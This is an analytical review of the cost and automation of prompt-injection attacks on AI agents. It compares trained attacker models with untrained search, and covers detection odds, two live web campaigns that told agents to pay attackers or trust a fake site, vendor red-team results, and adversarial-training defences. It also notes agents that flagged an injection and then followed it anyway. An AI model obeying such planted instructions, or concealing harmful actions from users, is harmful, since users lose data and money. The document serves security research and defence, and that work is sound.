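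An update to the agent can make a trained attacker useless before it has saved as many runs as its training took. If the developer fixes the weakness after 30 cases in the hypothetical example, the trained attacker has used 2,475 runs for what an untrained one could have done in 1,500. Updates can change success rates a great deal. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks imitating a model's private reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks arrived as chat messages, not through web pages, but the effect on the number of runs is the same. A technique that worked almost every time now needs more than ten tries on average.

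*SecPO* reports that retraining an agent raised the average cost of a successful adaptive attack from $5.92 to $34.90, and the average number of target queries from 109 to 227. The cost per query therefore nearly tripled, from about 5 cents to 15. These averages cover only successful attacks. An attacker also pays for the searches that fail, so the full cost per success must have been higher, especially after the retraining, when fewer attacks succeeded.

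An attacker model that transfers poorly must be trained again for each new agent. Suppose the attacker has 30 cases on each of three agents. If one trained model works on all three, the attack takes 2,625 runs in total. If each agent needs its own training, it takes 7,425, more than the 4,500 needed by the untrained attacker. AdvAgent's finished texts mostly failed when Xu and colleagues moved them to another model, so the higher figure may be more accurate for attacks of that kind.

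*Agent Against Agent* built its strategy library from eight combinations of task collection and target model, with 20 examples in each. That would take 1,600 runs if every example used ten tries. Attacking a new model then required no further training and took about ten tries per case. Attacks using the library succeeded in 61.9% of 21 test scenarios against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

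### What the published budgets count

Published budgets are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Attacker | Published amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AdvAgent | About 2,400 runs | Single steps of a web agent, all run before training |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 runs | One pair of user task and attacker's goal, training included |
| RL-Hammer, as Chen and colleagues ran it | 3,900 runs | One training on 114 banking tasks |
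| PISmith | 15,000 runs | One training on 100 cases |
| Slingshot | About 118,000 conversations, 156 GPU-hours | One training against an open model on the attacker's own machines |
| *Climbing the Hill* | About 90,000 runs, 78 GPU-hours | Three training stages, estimated from one |
| GPT-Red | About as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model | One training against many targets |

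AutoInject uses up to 260 runs on every pair, while RL-Hammer's whole training took 3,900, or 34 per training task. Fifteen pairs that use AutoInject's full budget therefore take as many runs as training RL-Hammer. On banking tasks with GPT-5 nano, AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% of pairs, so each success took between about 450 and 710 runs once the failures are included. RL-Hammer still has to make its attempts after training, though, and its model did poorly on tasks outside banking.

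Yin and colleagues give enough detail in *PISmith* to calculate how many test cases it takes for training to reduce the total number of runs. After its 15,000 training runs, PISmith made ten attempts on each of 1,700 test cases, for a total of 32,000 runs. Chao and colleagues' trial-and-error method, which involves no training, averaged 43.8 runs per case and would have used 2.3 times as many in total. PISmith therefore uses fewer runs overall after about 444 cases, or after 144 when compared with a search that averaged 114.2 runs per case. PISmith also succeeded more often than either method, so its advantage in runs per success is even larger. All of these were question-answering and document tasks, where a run is one model reply rather than a browser session.

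Search without a trained attacker can be very quick when the defence is weak. In *PIArena* (2026), a search that started from a ready-made list of strategies needed about 8 seconds per question and 1.0 to 4.6 rounds, depending on the defence. Training an attacker could hardly save enough time against such targets to be worthwhile.

Fewer figures exist for browser agents. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried a simple random search related to AutoInject and got no successes on browser tasks, but it allowed only five tries per combination of task and template. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per try would fail on 90% of combinations in five tries. The paper warns against concluding that trained attackers would fail too.

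Even a count of agent runs can leave out much of the attacker's work. *SIR* (2026) compares its own method with MUZZLE, allowing each method ten runs of a computer-use agent per task. SIR reached its first success in about half as many runs, but the comparison leaves out MUZZLE's first-stage tests on the agent's underlying model.

### Slingshot's fall from 52.3 attempts to 1.3

Nellessen and Kachman report the most striking drop in attempts. Against Qwen2.5-32B, their untrained attacker needed an average of 52.3 attempts for its first success, while their trained attacker, Slingshot, needed 1.3. Both averages cover only tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts.

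Leaving out unsolved tasks can make a poor attacker look efficient. An attacker that always succeeded on one task and never on the other 40 would score 1.0. Slingshot's chance of solving a task within ten attempts averaged 80.4%, up from 15.0%, but it would still have failed all ten attempts on roughly a fifth of the tasks, which the figure of 1.3 doesn't reflect. The test tasks were also unusually hard for the untrained attacker, so 52.3 is higher than it would be on ordinary tasks.

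The saving shrinks when the target changes:

| Target model | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, instructed to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 41.5 | 52.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.6 | 44.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.1 | 46.3 | 65.8 |

Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, training saved almost no attempts compared with telling the untrained model what to ask for, although Slingshot solved more tasks. Against GPT-5 nano, training made the attacker slower. Even against the model used in training, where it saved 51 attempts per solved task, the attacker would have to solve about 2,300 tasks to make up for the 118,000 practice conversations. However, Nellessen and Kachman ran those conversations on four of their own processors, where an attempt is much cheaper than one on a commercial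 product and nobody else can observe it.

### Money, machine time and human time

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), running a tool-calling banking agent through 192 attack scenarios cost about $8 with GPT-4o (4 cents per run) and about $30 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16 cents per run). At those prices, 2,400 runs would cost between $100 and $375. In the hypothetical example, each success would cost the untrained attacker $2 to $8 and the trained one 10 to 40 cents. A browser agent that takes dozens of screenshots would probably cost more per run.

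Writing the injection is cheap by comparison. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* lists the price of the model that writes the final attack as $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. Reading a page of 10,000 tokens and writing 1,000 would then cost about a sixth of a cent. This does not include running the target, local training or the other models that analyse past attempts, and the paper says it therefore cannot compare total costs. It also argues against calling a five-round attack "one query".

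*AutoPI* comes closest to a full comparison. It counts the tokens that each attacker and its target generate on local machines and converts them to GPU time. *AutoPI*'s own attacker, which needs no training, used about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt. The trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* used 1.8, or at least 4.7 when a share of its training is included. The strategy-library system from *Agent Against Agent* used about 14 because it generated around ten thousand tokens per attempt. Since it makes few attempts, it suits an attacker who is more worried about detection than computing costs.

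With 51 GPU-hours each, the trained attacker broke 84.1% of AgentDojo scenarios and *AutoPI*'s best strategy broke 68.2%. Training alone took an estimated 78 GPU-hours, but the trained attacker stays within the 51-hour limit because *AutoPI* divides the training time over 99,000 attempts on two benchmarks and counts only each attempt's share. Training the attacker for this one benchmark would bring its total to about 97 GPU-hours, compared with 38 for the untrained method. At these rates, the trained attacker would have to break about 2,250 scenarios to save as many GPU-hours as its training took.

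Breaking a scenario takes many more runs when the target model is more resistant. *AutoPI*'s most varied strategy used about 750 runs per broken scenario on Qwen3.6-35B. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it used 44,500 runs to break six of 97 scenarios, or about 7,400 runs each. A fixed template had already broken four of those six on the first try. The trained attacker broke five scenarios in 9,700 runs. According to *AutoPI*, another training stage against the next, more resistant model was too expensive for the *Climbing the Hill* project.

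An attacker who downloads someone else's trained model avoids most of the fixed cost. *AutoPI* did this with the attacker model from *Climbing the Hill*, which had not been trained on Qwen3.6-35B. An attacker who does this doesn't need to calculate a break-even point, at least until the agents improve.

The cost of human time is harder to estimate. Wallace and colleagues describe human testing as time-intensive but don't say how many hours it took. The public competition's $40,000 in prizes comes to about $4.60 per successful attempt, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of labor, since most participants' hours went unpaid. A trained attacker also needs human work, because someone has to build the practice environment and write a test for whether each goal was met.

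### Costs outside the experiments

In an experiment, researchers put the injected text where the agent will read it. A real attacker has to get it onto a page that people's agents visit, which may mean buying an advertisement, posting a comment or controlling the website. AdvAgent's attacker needs to control the website, which probably costs far more than the 2,400 runs.

Once an injection is on a public page, further tries use none of the attacker's computing, because each visitor pays to run their own agent. The attacker is limited by the number of suitable visits. If a page gets 10,000 visits, 1% of them come from agents, and 5% of those agents are doing a relevant task, the attacker gets five chances. An injection that works 40% of the time would succeed about twice, while one that works 2% of the time would probably never succeed. Training helps here by making each of these few chances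 more likely to succeed.

Failed tries can also expose the attacker, as *AutoPI* points out. Suppose a company detects each failed try with probability $d$ and then shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding first is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker with a 2% success rate has a 29% chance of succeeding before detection, and one with a 40% success rate has a 93% chance. Low-cost runs are little use to an attacker who loses the account after twenty of them. Attackers can avoid this risk by practising on a copy of the product, and Nellessen and Kachman warn that companies therefore can't rely on spotting suspicious use of their own services. But practising on a copy helps only if the attacks also work on the real product.

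Successful attacks can be discovered too, and they are easier to notice when they disrupt the user's task. In *SecPO*'s tests on one benchmark, 140 attacks still worked on the retrained agent. Of these, 65 disrupted the user's task, while the agent still completed the task in the other 75.

Finally, the attacker has to gain something from a successful attack. In the share example, the user ends up with one share of company B, and the purchase does not noticeably enrich anyone else. An attacker who steals data has to find a buyer, and a bank may reverse a fraudulent payment. If only one successful attack in ten brings in money, the cost per profitable attack is ten times the cost per successful attack.

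### The developer's position and the outsider's

A developer and an outsider pay for the same things on very different terms:

| | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Already owns it at large scale | Rents it or uses a small model |
| Result of a try | Reasoning, actions and often token probabilities | Visible behaviour, or a copy's behaviour |
| Risk from failed tries | None | Detection, closed accounts |
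| Effect of an update | Can retrain the attacker before release | May have to start again |
| What counts as enough | Finding the weaknesses that others could exploit | One attack that pays |

OpenAI argues that the first four rows favour the developer. It can see inside its models, knows its own defences and has more computing power than outside attackers, so it hopes to find attacks before they do and fix them sooner. It aims to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", but does not expect to solve prompt injection completely. GPT-Red's enormous fixed cost is easier to justify by this aim than by the cost per attack, because a single improvement to the agent protects every user. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red to itself, so outsiders cannot use it to avoid the cost of training their own attacker.

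*AutoPI* points out that a defender has to resist every technique, because an attacker needs only one that works. If an agent has 20 separate weaknesses and the developer has a 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all 20 is only 36%. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to text posing as a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%, so the general attacker had evidently missed much of what that technique could do.

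Nellessen and Kachman also argue that robust defence takes retraining on a massive scale, while an attacker can learn with "negligible compute". Their results support this only in part, since Slingshot did well against some models and almost never succeeded against others. Training with so little compute seems to be enough when the target shares a weakness with the practice model, but is nearly useless otherwise.

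I find OpenAI's argument more convincing for attacks that need many victims, and the reply more convincing for attacks on a single valuable victim. An outsider who wants to divert thousands of small purchases has to keep an injection working long enough to recover the training and placement costs. A developer can prevent that by noticing the attack and updating the agent within days. An attacker who wants one company's confidential files needs the injection to work only once, so updating the agent the next day would be too late.

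## How far attacks on deployed agents are automated

To attack a deployed agent, meaning one that people use, an attacker has to choose a target and a goal, write the injection, place it where the agent will read it, learn whether it worked, adapt it and profit from the attack. In experiments, trained attacker models do most of the writing and adapting. Researchers usually handle the other stages themselves or leave them out.

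### Choosing a target and a goal

In most experiments, the researchers choose the goal before the attacker starts. Participants in the public competition knew the exact tool call they had to trigger and could read the whole conversation before the injection. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would first have to find out which tools the agent has, or a particular email's identifier.

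This knowledge matters because each of their goals is close to what the agent is already doing. In one scenario, the agent is sorting a user's email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user misses the deadline. To do this to a real person, an attacker has to know that the message exists and stand to gain from the missed deadline.

An attacker can avoid most of this research by choosing a goal that applies to almost any victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. A program can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without anyone picking the victims, and the email threatens every agent asked to summarise one of those inboxes. An attacker who wants a particular company's confidential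 files can't skip the research as easily.

In a simulation, models can make some of an attacker's choices. GPT-Red chose which of ten data-theft tasks to work on next, and MUZZLE ranks the places on a site where an attacker could write. But people had set up the accounts, files and pages beforehand, and success meant reaching a goal in the simulation rather than making money.

### Writing the text: people and models

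The competition is the best available measure of how well people can attack agents by hand. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a screen. The screen scenarios, which are the closest to web agents, used simple websites, such as a booking system, with injections in sidebars, advertisements and other places an outsider might control.

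Participants had to get the agent to take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing this to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a judge model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Because an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent carried it out but then mentioned it, the success rates are probably lower than they would be under a rule like AdvAgent's, which considers only the action.

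Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. On every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas when the competition ended. They also did not become much more efficient as a group. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average rate understates what the best human attackers can do.

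Dziemian and colleagues turned off reasoning in ten of the 13 models to make the comparison fair to models that lack it. It is unclear how much this affected the results. In Anthropic's later tests, when Claude Opus 5 was operating a screen, attacks succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without it. In the coding tests, the model did slightly worse with reasoning against the strongest attacker.

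GPT-Red's injections did far better than the human competitors' in OpenAI's replica of these scenarios, so the evidence for automation is stronger for writing injections than for any other stage of an attack. But people still contribute to some of the leading attackers. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, combines search and reinforcement learning with insights from people, and Anthropic used professional testers' attacks for its browser test.

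### Placing it where an agent will read it

Each competition scenario had one fixed slot for the injection, in content the agent was certain to receive, and Anthropic chose browser environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Published success rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed once the agent has reached the injection.

Real attackers have to get agents to find their injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers built their own site and manipulated search engines into ranking it highly, so that agents searching the web would be more likely to find it.

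One site posed as the documentation for a software library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The other site had a web address similar to that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. The attackers hid their instructions from human visitors by moving text off the visible page or putting it in metadata meant for machines.

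These attackers controlled the page's code, as AdvAgent's attacker does, but they did not control a site the user already trusted. This makes placement much easier, because anyone can publish a page. It also avoids part of *WASP*'s objection that somebody who controls a checkout page doesn't need an agent. But the attackers had to get agents to open an unfamiliar site and believe it. They got agents to open it by manipulating search results, which was already a common way to reach human victims. Mascellino does not report how much of this the attackers automated.

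Zscaler's two cases don't show how common planted text is on the web. The larger collection in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* suggests that hidden text is in real use but much of it is ineffective.

### Learning whether it worked

Competition participants read the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit that attempt for judging. Someone running a live attack rarely gets this feedback.

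The payment scam gives the attacker some feedback, because money arrives in the wallet when it works. But the attacker learns little from a failure, since the agent may have refused to pay, had no means of paying or never read the hidden text. The fake DeBank site provides even less feedback, because it succeeds when an agent recommends the site to someone, and the attackers may see only an extra visitor.

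This stage is simple to automate once there is something to watch, such as a wallet or an inbox. Getting any signal is harder, especially from failed attempts.

### Adapting to current agents

Most of the detailed figures on current agents come from Anthropic. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 broke down prompt injection results by type of agent and that other companies' cards did not.

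Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later and did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a newer card from November, which also covers prompt injection. The Fable 5.1 figures below therefore describe a September agent that is no longer the newest.

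Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without additional safeguards. In the coding and screen tests, the safeguards were probes that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Agent and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
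|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, attacks reused from an older model | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

The browser test, whose result looks the most reassuring, shows how well old attacks transfer to Fable 5.1. Testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then ran them on newer models, so the attacker did not adapt to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of similar attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios would be consistent with that result. The product always runs the probes, so it has no version without safeguards.

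Separate filters for hacking and biology pass some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the table includes the older model's failures. In the browser test without safeguards, Opus 4.8 handled only 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of the attempts it handled succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those Fable 5.1 handled. This is not a clean comparison of the two models, because the attacks that set off the filters may differ from the others. The combined rate is the relevant one for users, who cannot choose which model handles an injection.

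#### A better attacker changes the result

The coding tests show how much a success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the older Shade attacker on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. It trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the success rates per attempt for models with reasoning turned on and no additional safeguards:

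| Target model | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst without any change to the model. Someone choosing an agent from the first column would have badly misjudged Opus 5. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the second column were on requests handled by the older model, where attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

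The safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt for Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, down from 38. Even a modest success rate is usually enough to produce at least one success in 200 attempts. At 12.80% per attempt, an attacker would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if the attempts were independent. The safeguards would help much more against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

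Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are reasonable, but the second is weaker when attackers can rehearse on an agent they run themselves. The 56.87% figure is best read as a measure of how vulnerable the target remains to a well-prepared attacker, not as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

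Agents that operate a screen seem to have become much better at resisting prompt injection during 2026. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. But Anthropic reports results for the newer Shade attacker only in coding, and a similarly improved attacker might raise success rates against screen-operating agents too.

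#### Evidence from browsers

Anthropic's earlier test of its Chrome extension is more relevant here because the attacker kept trying, with 100 attempts per environment. It tried and combined many injection techniques already known to work. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A trained attacker might also find new techniques.

In Anthropic's browser test, the reused attacks succeeded in only 2 of 110 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 with no additional safeguards. In *BrowseSafe++*, an attacker that could revise its text succeeded in nearly a third of tasks against the same model. The two tests used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so revision may not explain the whole gap, but Anthropic's figure would probably be considerably higher if the attacker could adapt.

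The Decoder, another technology news site, reported that Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios and described it as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. In the later test of Opus 5 with 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven when Anthropic turned off the safeguards and in none with them on. The results therefore support that description only for the product as a whole, not the model alone, and only against these attacks.

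#### Comparing companies

Gray Swan also runs a fixed set of successful human attacks on models from different companies. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic had turned off its protections specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so the gap between the models themselves could be even larger.

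However, these attacks don't adapt to the target, and the results depend on how recent the attacks are. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% on an earlier version of the set. It was 4.8% on the later version, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Changes in how Gray Swan ran the tests may explain part of these increases, but the new attacks are an obvious reason.

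In the adaptive tests of both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash described earlier, an automated attacker that could make repeated attempts succeeded in many scenarios. The tests differ too much to rank the companies.

### Profiting

Experiments usually end when the agent follows the injected instruction, but a criminal still has to make money from the result. On the fake documentation site, this step is direct because the injected instruction is to make a payment.

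Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 language models, and four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. If 1,000 agents with access to money read the page and the same share paid $3 each, the attackers would collect about $460. This assumes that all 26 models are equally common, which they surely aren't, but it shows that attackers need many visits to make such a small payment worthwhile. The site's owners also used it to try to defraud human developers, so they did not depend on agents for their income.

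The fake DeBank site was less effective in Zscaler's test. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. An agent that looks up the real address first may therefore avoid the mistake without recognising the injection.

The websites were real, but these payments and ratings came from Zscaler's own isolated tests. The tests show that some models would fall for the text, but Mascellino gives no number of actual victims. In contrast, GPT-Red's vending machine attack used a trained attacker against a working target, but it was run by researchers rather than criminals.

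Mascellino also does not report who or what wrote the injections, so the two campaigns are not evidence that criminals use trained attacker models. Neither campaign needed such a model, since each gave visiting agents a single pretext that a person could easily have written. General reports of AI-assisted crime aren't evidence of this use either. VentureBeat cites a security company's finding that attackers use AI to move faster from breaking into a system to doing damage, but this differs from using AI to plant text for someone else's agent.

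A trained attacker model could make such campaigns more profitable by finding wording that works on some of the 22 models that did not pay. The attacks would still work only on agents that reach the page and have permission to spend money.

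## Training agents against attacker models, and other safeguards

In adversarial training, a developer trains the agent on injections that an attacker model finds, so that the agent learns to finish the user's task even when the page contains hostile text. How well this works depends largely on whether the attacks keep changing as the agent learns. Other safeguards limit what an agent can do, so they can work even when the planted text misleads it.

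### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

The simplest adversarial training uses a fixed set of injections, usually from a few handwritten templates. An agent can do well in training by learning to recognize those templates. An attacker who can test new wording on the trained agent then only has to find text that doesn't resemble them.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a tool-calling agent running on Qwen3.5-9B against fixed injection templates, then tested it against templates and an adaptive attacker model that revises its injections as the agent responds. Training reduced the templates' success rate from 13.1% to 5.0%, but the adaptive attacker's only from 41.3% to 31.0%. When the same training used GRPO, the rates were 6.2% and 39.8%, so GRPO barely helped against the adaptive attacker.

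Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the open model trained to resist injections, has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues report that template attacks "fail outright" against it, while AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time. Some of the difference is because AutoInject gets many more tries, but anyone who can run the model can also try many times. According to Hashmi and colleagues, the adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* also got past Meta-SecAlign and StruQ, an earlier defence that uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data.

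In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on Qwen3-4B. The most successful template attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. This gap overstates the effect of adapting, because the template tests used 420 AgentDojo tasks, while the adaptive tests used 40 that the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable. Their explanation for the gap is still plausible. Most of these defences judge whether text looks like an injection, and the attacker writes that text. They argue that an agent should instead check its actions against the user's request, which the attacker cannot change.

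### Training on one attacker's record

He and colleagues' own defence, RETA, trains the attacker first and the agent afterwards. It comes from the same three universities as PIPETTE and uses a similar catalogue of attack techniques. The procedure has three steps:

1. The attacker model learns some basic attacks by imitation, then trains by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the untrained agent. It earns a reward for injections that work and another for techniques missing from the catalogue. The system stores every injection that works.
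2. The agent learns to write out its reasoning before it acts. Its examples come from runs in which a template attack worked but the agent also finished the user's task. The untrained model rewrites these as safe runs.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the stored injections. It earns separate rewards for not doing the attacker's task, for completing the user's task and for its reasoning. A judge model checks that the reasoning points out any text trying to redirect the agent, and that it justifies the next tool calls from the user's request alone.

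The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B as percentages. The new templates are of types that RETA did not use in training, and the genetic search is an adaptive attack on the 40 vulnerable tasks.

| Training | Clean tasks completed | Hijacked, new templates | Hijacked, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| Fixed attacks | 44.3 | 26.0 | 50.0 |
| The attacker model's record | 55.7 | 4.2 | 17.5 |
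| Full RETA | 60.8 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on better attacks. The search still hijacked the agent on 20 of the 40 tasks after training on fixed attacks, on 7 after training on the attacker model's record, and on 3 after the full method. Training on fixed attacks also made the agent fail 17 of the 97 clean tasks, compared with one for the full method.

Training an agent against an attacker model doesn't guarantee that it will resist other injections, however. In a pilot, He and colleagues added RL-Hammer's injections to the training data, and the success rate of one family of unseen templates rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RL-Hammer had mostly produced two kinds of injection, and the agent had learned to resist mainly those.

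He and colleagues also ran AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith against the finished agent, and none did better than the genetic search. Successes may have been too rare for the trained attackers to learn from, so this result may overstate the agent's robustness. An attacker trained in stages, as in *Climbing the Hill*, would be a harder test.

In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that the injected goal was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The security reward depends only on how the run ends, so training never directly checks whether each action follows from the reasoning before it. RETA's attacker also never attacks the retrained agent, so any new weaknesses that training creates are missing from the record.

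### Training the attacker and agent together

If both models keep training, the attacker can look for weaknesses in each new version of the agent. But the two may repeat a cycle in which the agent learns to resist technique A, the attacker switches to B, the agent learns to resist B but loses its resistance to A, and the attacker goes back to A.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a system that trains a web agent and an attacker model against each other. The agent works in a browser, reading a simplified text version of each page, and the attacker tries to make the agent reveal the user's private data. Both models start by imitating successful runs of larger models. In each later round, the agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, so it keeps practising against old attacks.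 The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it isn't rewarded for attacks that work only on outdated agents.

ARLAS produced the safest agent of those Wang and colleagues compared on new browser tasks. The benefit was much smaller on AgentDojo, which has different tasks and attacks. Attack success there fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for the Gemma 3 12B agent and from 1.6% to 1.4% for the Qwen3 14B agent. When training left out the earlier attackers, attacks on the Gemma agent succeeded 6.6% of the time, slightly more often than before training. Wang and colleagues also found that the injections grew more varied. However, they measured variety by comparing embeddings, and RL-Hammer's attacker had raised a similar score without changing its technique.

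In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to web agents that see both a screenshot and a text outline of the page. Their system, DMAST, uses one model as both attacker and agent, with different instructions for each. To test how much the screenshot matters, they first had the attacker add the same kind of element to each page, such as a false error message with a form, and showed the agent the change in the text, the screenshot or both. The agent revealed private data in 24.1% of runs when only the text changed, 34.4% when only the screenshot changed and 35.7% when both did. Training on text injections alone would therefore leave such an agent exposed to attacks through the screenshot.

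DMAST begins with imitation of a stronger model and ends with self-play. In the stage between, Liu and colleagues take a successful run on clean pages, add an attack to each page and keep the original action as the right answer. Another model, which sees both the clean and the attacked page, writes reasoning that leads to this action without mentioning the attack. RETA instead rewards an agent for pointing out the injected text. Naming the injection makes the agent's decisions easier to check, while ignoring it may make the agent less likely to argue with it. Nobody has compared the two kinds of reasoning on the same agent.

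DMAST cut attack success from 41.2% to 21.4% and raised task completion from 6.2% to 10.2% on a selection of realistic web tasks outside the training set. The trained agent still leaked the user's data about twice as often as it finished the task. The attacker could add working page elements at every step, which is more than a commenter or advertiser could do.

#### CoER and its final stage

CoER, Zhang and colleagues' system, keeps earlier versions of both the attacker and the agent as opponents. Its attacker can also inject text several times during one run, reading the agent's visible actions in between. Against the untrained agent, the attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time when it saw both the agent's actions and its own previous attempts, and 29.6% when it saw neither.

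After training the agent and attacker together, CoER trains the agent to imitate successful runs by two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saved attackers attack these models, and programs select the runs in which the model resisted the attack and completed the task. The table shows the results under adaptive attack, in per cent. Safe completion means the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed.

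| Training | Attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Fixed templates | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Together, newest opponents only | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Together, with earlier opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| The same, plus imitation | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Training the two models together lowered attack success by only about five points more than training on fixed templates did. The imitation stage accounts for most of the final result. Zhang and colleagues tested what the earlier stages contribute to it by varying the starting agent and the attacks used to collect the examples:

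| Starting agent | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under the saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained with the attacker | 9.0% | 0.3% |

So even an untrained agent became fairly resistant by imitating stronger models that faced fixed attacks. Joint training and the attackers it produced both then increased that resistance. But attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded only 0.4% of the time, and the agent presumably acquired some of that model's resistance. A company that already has the most resistant agent has no such model to imitate, although it could train on its own agent's best runs.

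The rate of 0.2% applies to one attempt by an attacker from CoER's own training. Four of the saved attackers, given two attempts each, together broke 5.0% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also kept training an attacker against the finished agent, and its success rate peaked at 0.6% of the runs in which the agent reached an injection. Few researchers run this test, but it has the same problem of rare rewards.

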